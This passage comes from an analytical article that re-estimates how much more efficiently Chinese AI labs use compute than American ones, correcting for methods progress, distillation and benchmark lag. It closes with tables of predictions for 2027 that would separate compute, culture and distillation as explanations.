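where T is the lag that compute predicts and t is the actual lag, both in years. With an actual lag of eight months, M is 4.0 if compute predicts 24 months and 6.7 if it predicts 30, which is close to the published range. With a lag of six months, M runs from 4.8 to 8.0.

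The calculation makes Chinese labs look more efficient than they are. Azhar and Petrovic assume that training methods stay about equally good over time, but a Chinese lab with the compute of 2023 can use the methods of 2025. M compares today's Chinese methods with American methods from six to eight months ago, so comparing methods of the same date requires dividing M by the progress American labs made in the meantime. At the historical rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that lowers the full range of M from 4.0–8.0 to 2.2–5.1. This correction also reduces the expected lag, so two countries with equally good methods and an eightfold difference in compute would be only about 13 months apart.

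Distillation lowers the estimate further. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It cites Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. If distillation only halves the compute that Chinese labs need, their own advantage falls to a factor of between 1.1 and 2.5.

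The lag depends on the benchmark. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, while forecasts for the coming year go as high as nine. There may be hardly any lag on everyday work, though there is one on other tasks. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

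The table shows how these choices change the result. Each row after the second starts from the second and makes one further change.

| Assumption | Efficiency advantage of Chinese labs |
|---|---|
| Azhar and Petrovic's figures, as reconstructed | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| American methods improved 2.5-fold a year | 2.2 to 5.1 |
| Distillation also halves the compute needed | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| The lag is three months | 4.9 to 8.3 |
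| The lag is nine months | 1.8 to 3.1 |

Open publication is harder to put into the formula because it changes whose compute should count. On Pilz and Khan's projection, DeepSeek has a thirty-ninth of the compute of the average large American developer. With that ratio and an eight-month lag, the original method would give it an advantage of nearly 20-fold. But DeepSeek also learns from experiments at other labs. If the five largest Chinese developers count as a single lab, the same method gives an advantage of about 1.1-fold. Both extremes are unrealistic, since the labs share many results but not their chips.

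RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country with an eighth of another's compute can still concentrate enough chips in one place to train a very good model, but it will train fewer such models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The age of a country's best model is therefore a poor measure of its compute shortage.

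Chinese labs probably get more from each unit of compute than American labs, but the advantage is likely smaller than four- to sevenfold, and only part of it comes from their own work. Azhar and Petrovic compare the labs to Toyota, which developed its efficient production methods when steel and capital were scarce. Their calculation can't show whether scarcity had the same effect on Chinese labs, because it measures the combined effect of everything that raises capability without raising compute.

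### What 2027 could reveal

The restrictions of November 2026 will affect labs differently. Moonshot stands to lose rented chips and access to the models it learned from. DeepSeek has also lost good teacher models, but it has more than $20 billion of new money and can spend some of it on chips. If Moonshot falls behind while DeepSeek catches up, compute would explain the difference better than distillation, since both labs have lost access to American models.

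Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to replace what the labs lose quickly enough to affect this test. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even if it doubled its output to four million chips in 2027. DeepSeek's culture is a bigger complication because the company is hiring many experienced engineers just as it gets more compute. Epoch AI notes that American labs could also pull ahead by using their better models in their own research, even if the compute gap stays the same.

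The predictions below treat each explanation as if it were the only one. The lags in the first row assume that the American frontier keeps advancing steadily.

| What to watch in 2027 | If compute matters most | If culture matters most | If distillation matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models | Grows through the year as American labs add chips | Stays at about four to eight months | Jumps by a few months as stored answers go out of date |
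| Labs that fall behind | Those that rented chips abroad, especially Moonshot | Those that lose key researchers or chase benchmark scores, whatever their compute | Those that relied most on Claude and GPT; Seed the least affected |
| Main weaknesses | Smaller models, less world knowledge, longer gaps between releases | Few new directions, even at labs with plenty of chips | Reasoning and long agent tasks |
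| DeepSeek, with more money and staff | Gains on its rivals as new chips arrive | Gains only if it still lets researchers pursue their own ideas as it grows | Falls behind despite its new chips |
| ByteDance's model of up to 10 trillion parameters | Clearly the best in China | Little better than smaller Chinese models | Catches up with rivals that can no longer distil |
| New methods | Fewer that labs have tested at large scale | Still mostly from DeepSeek and Moonshot | Little change in architecture; slower progress in post-training |
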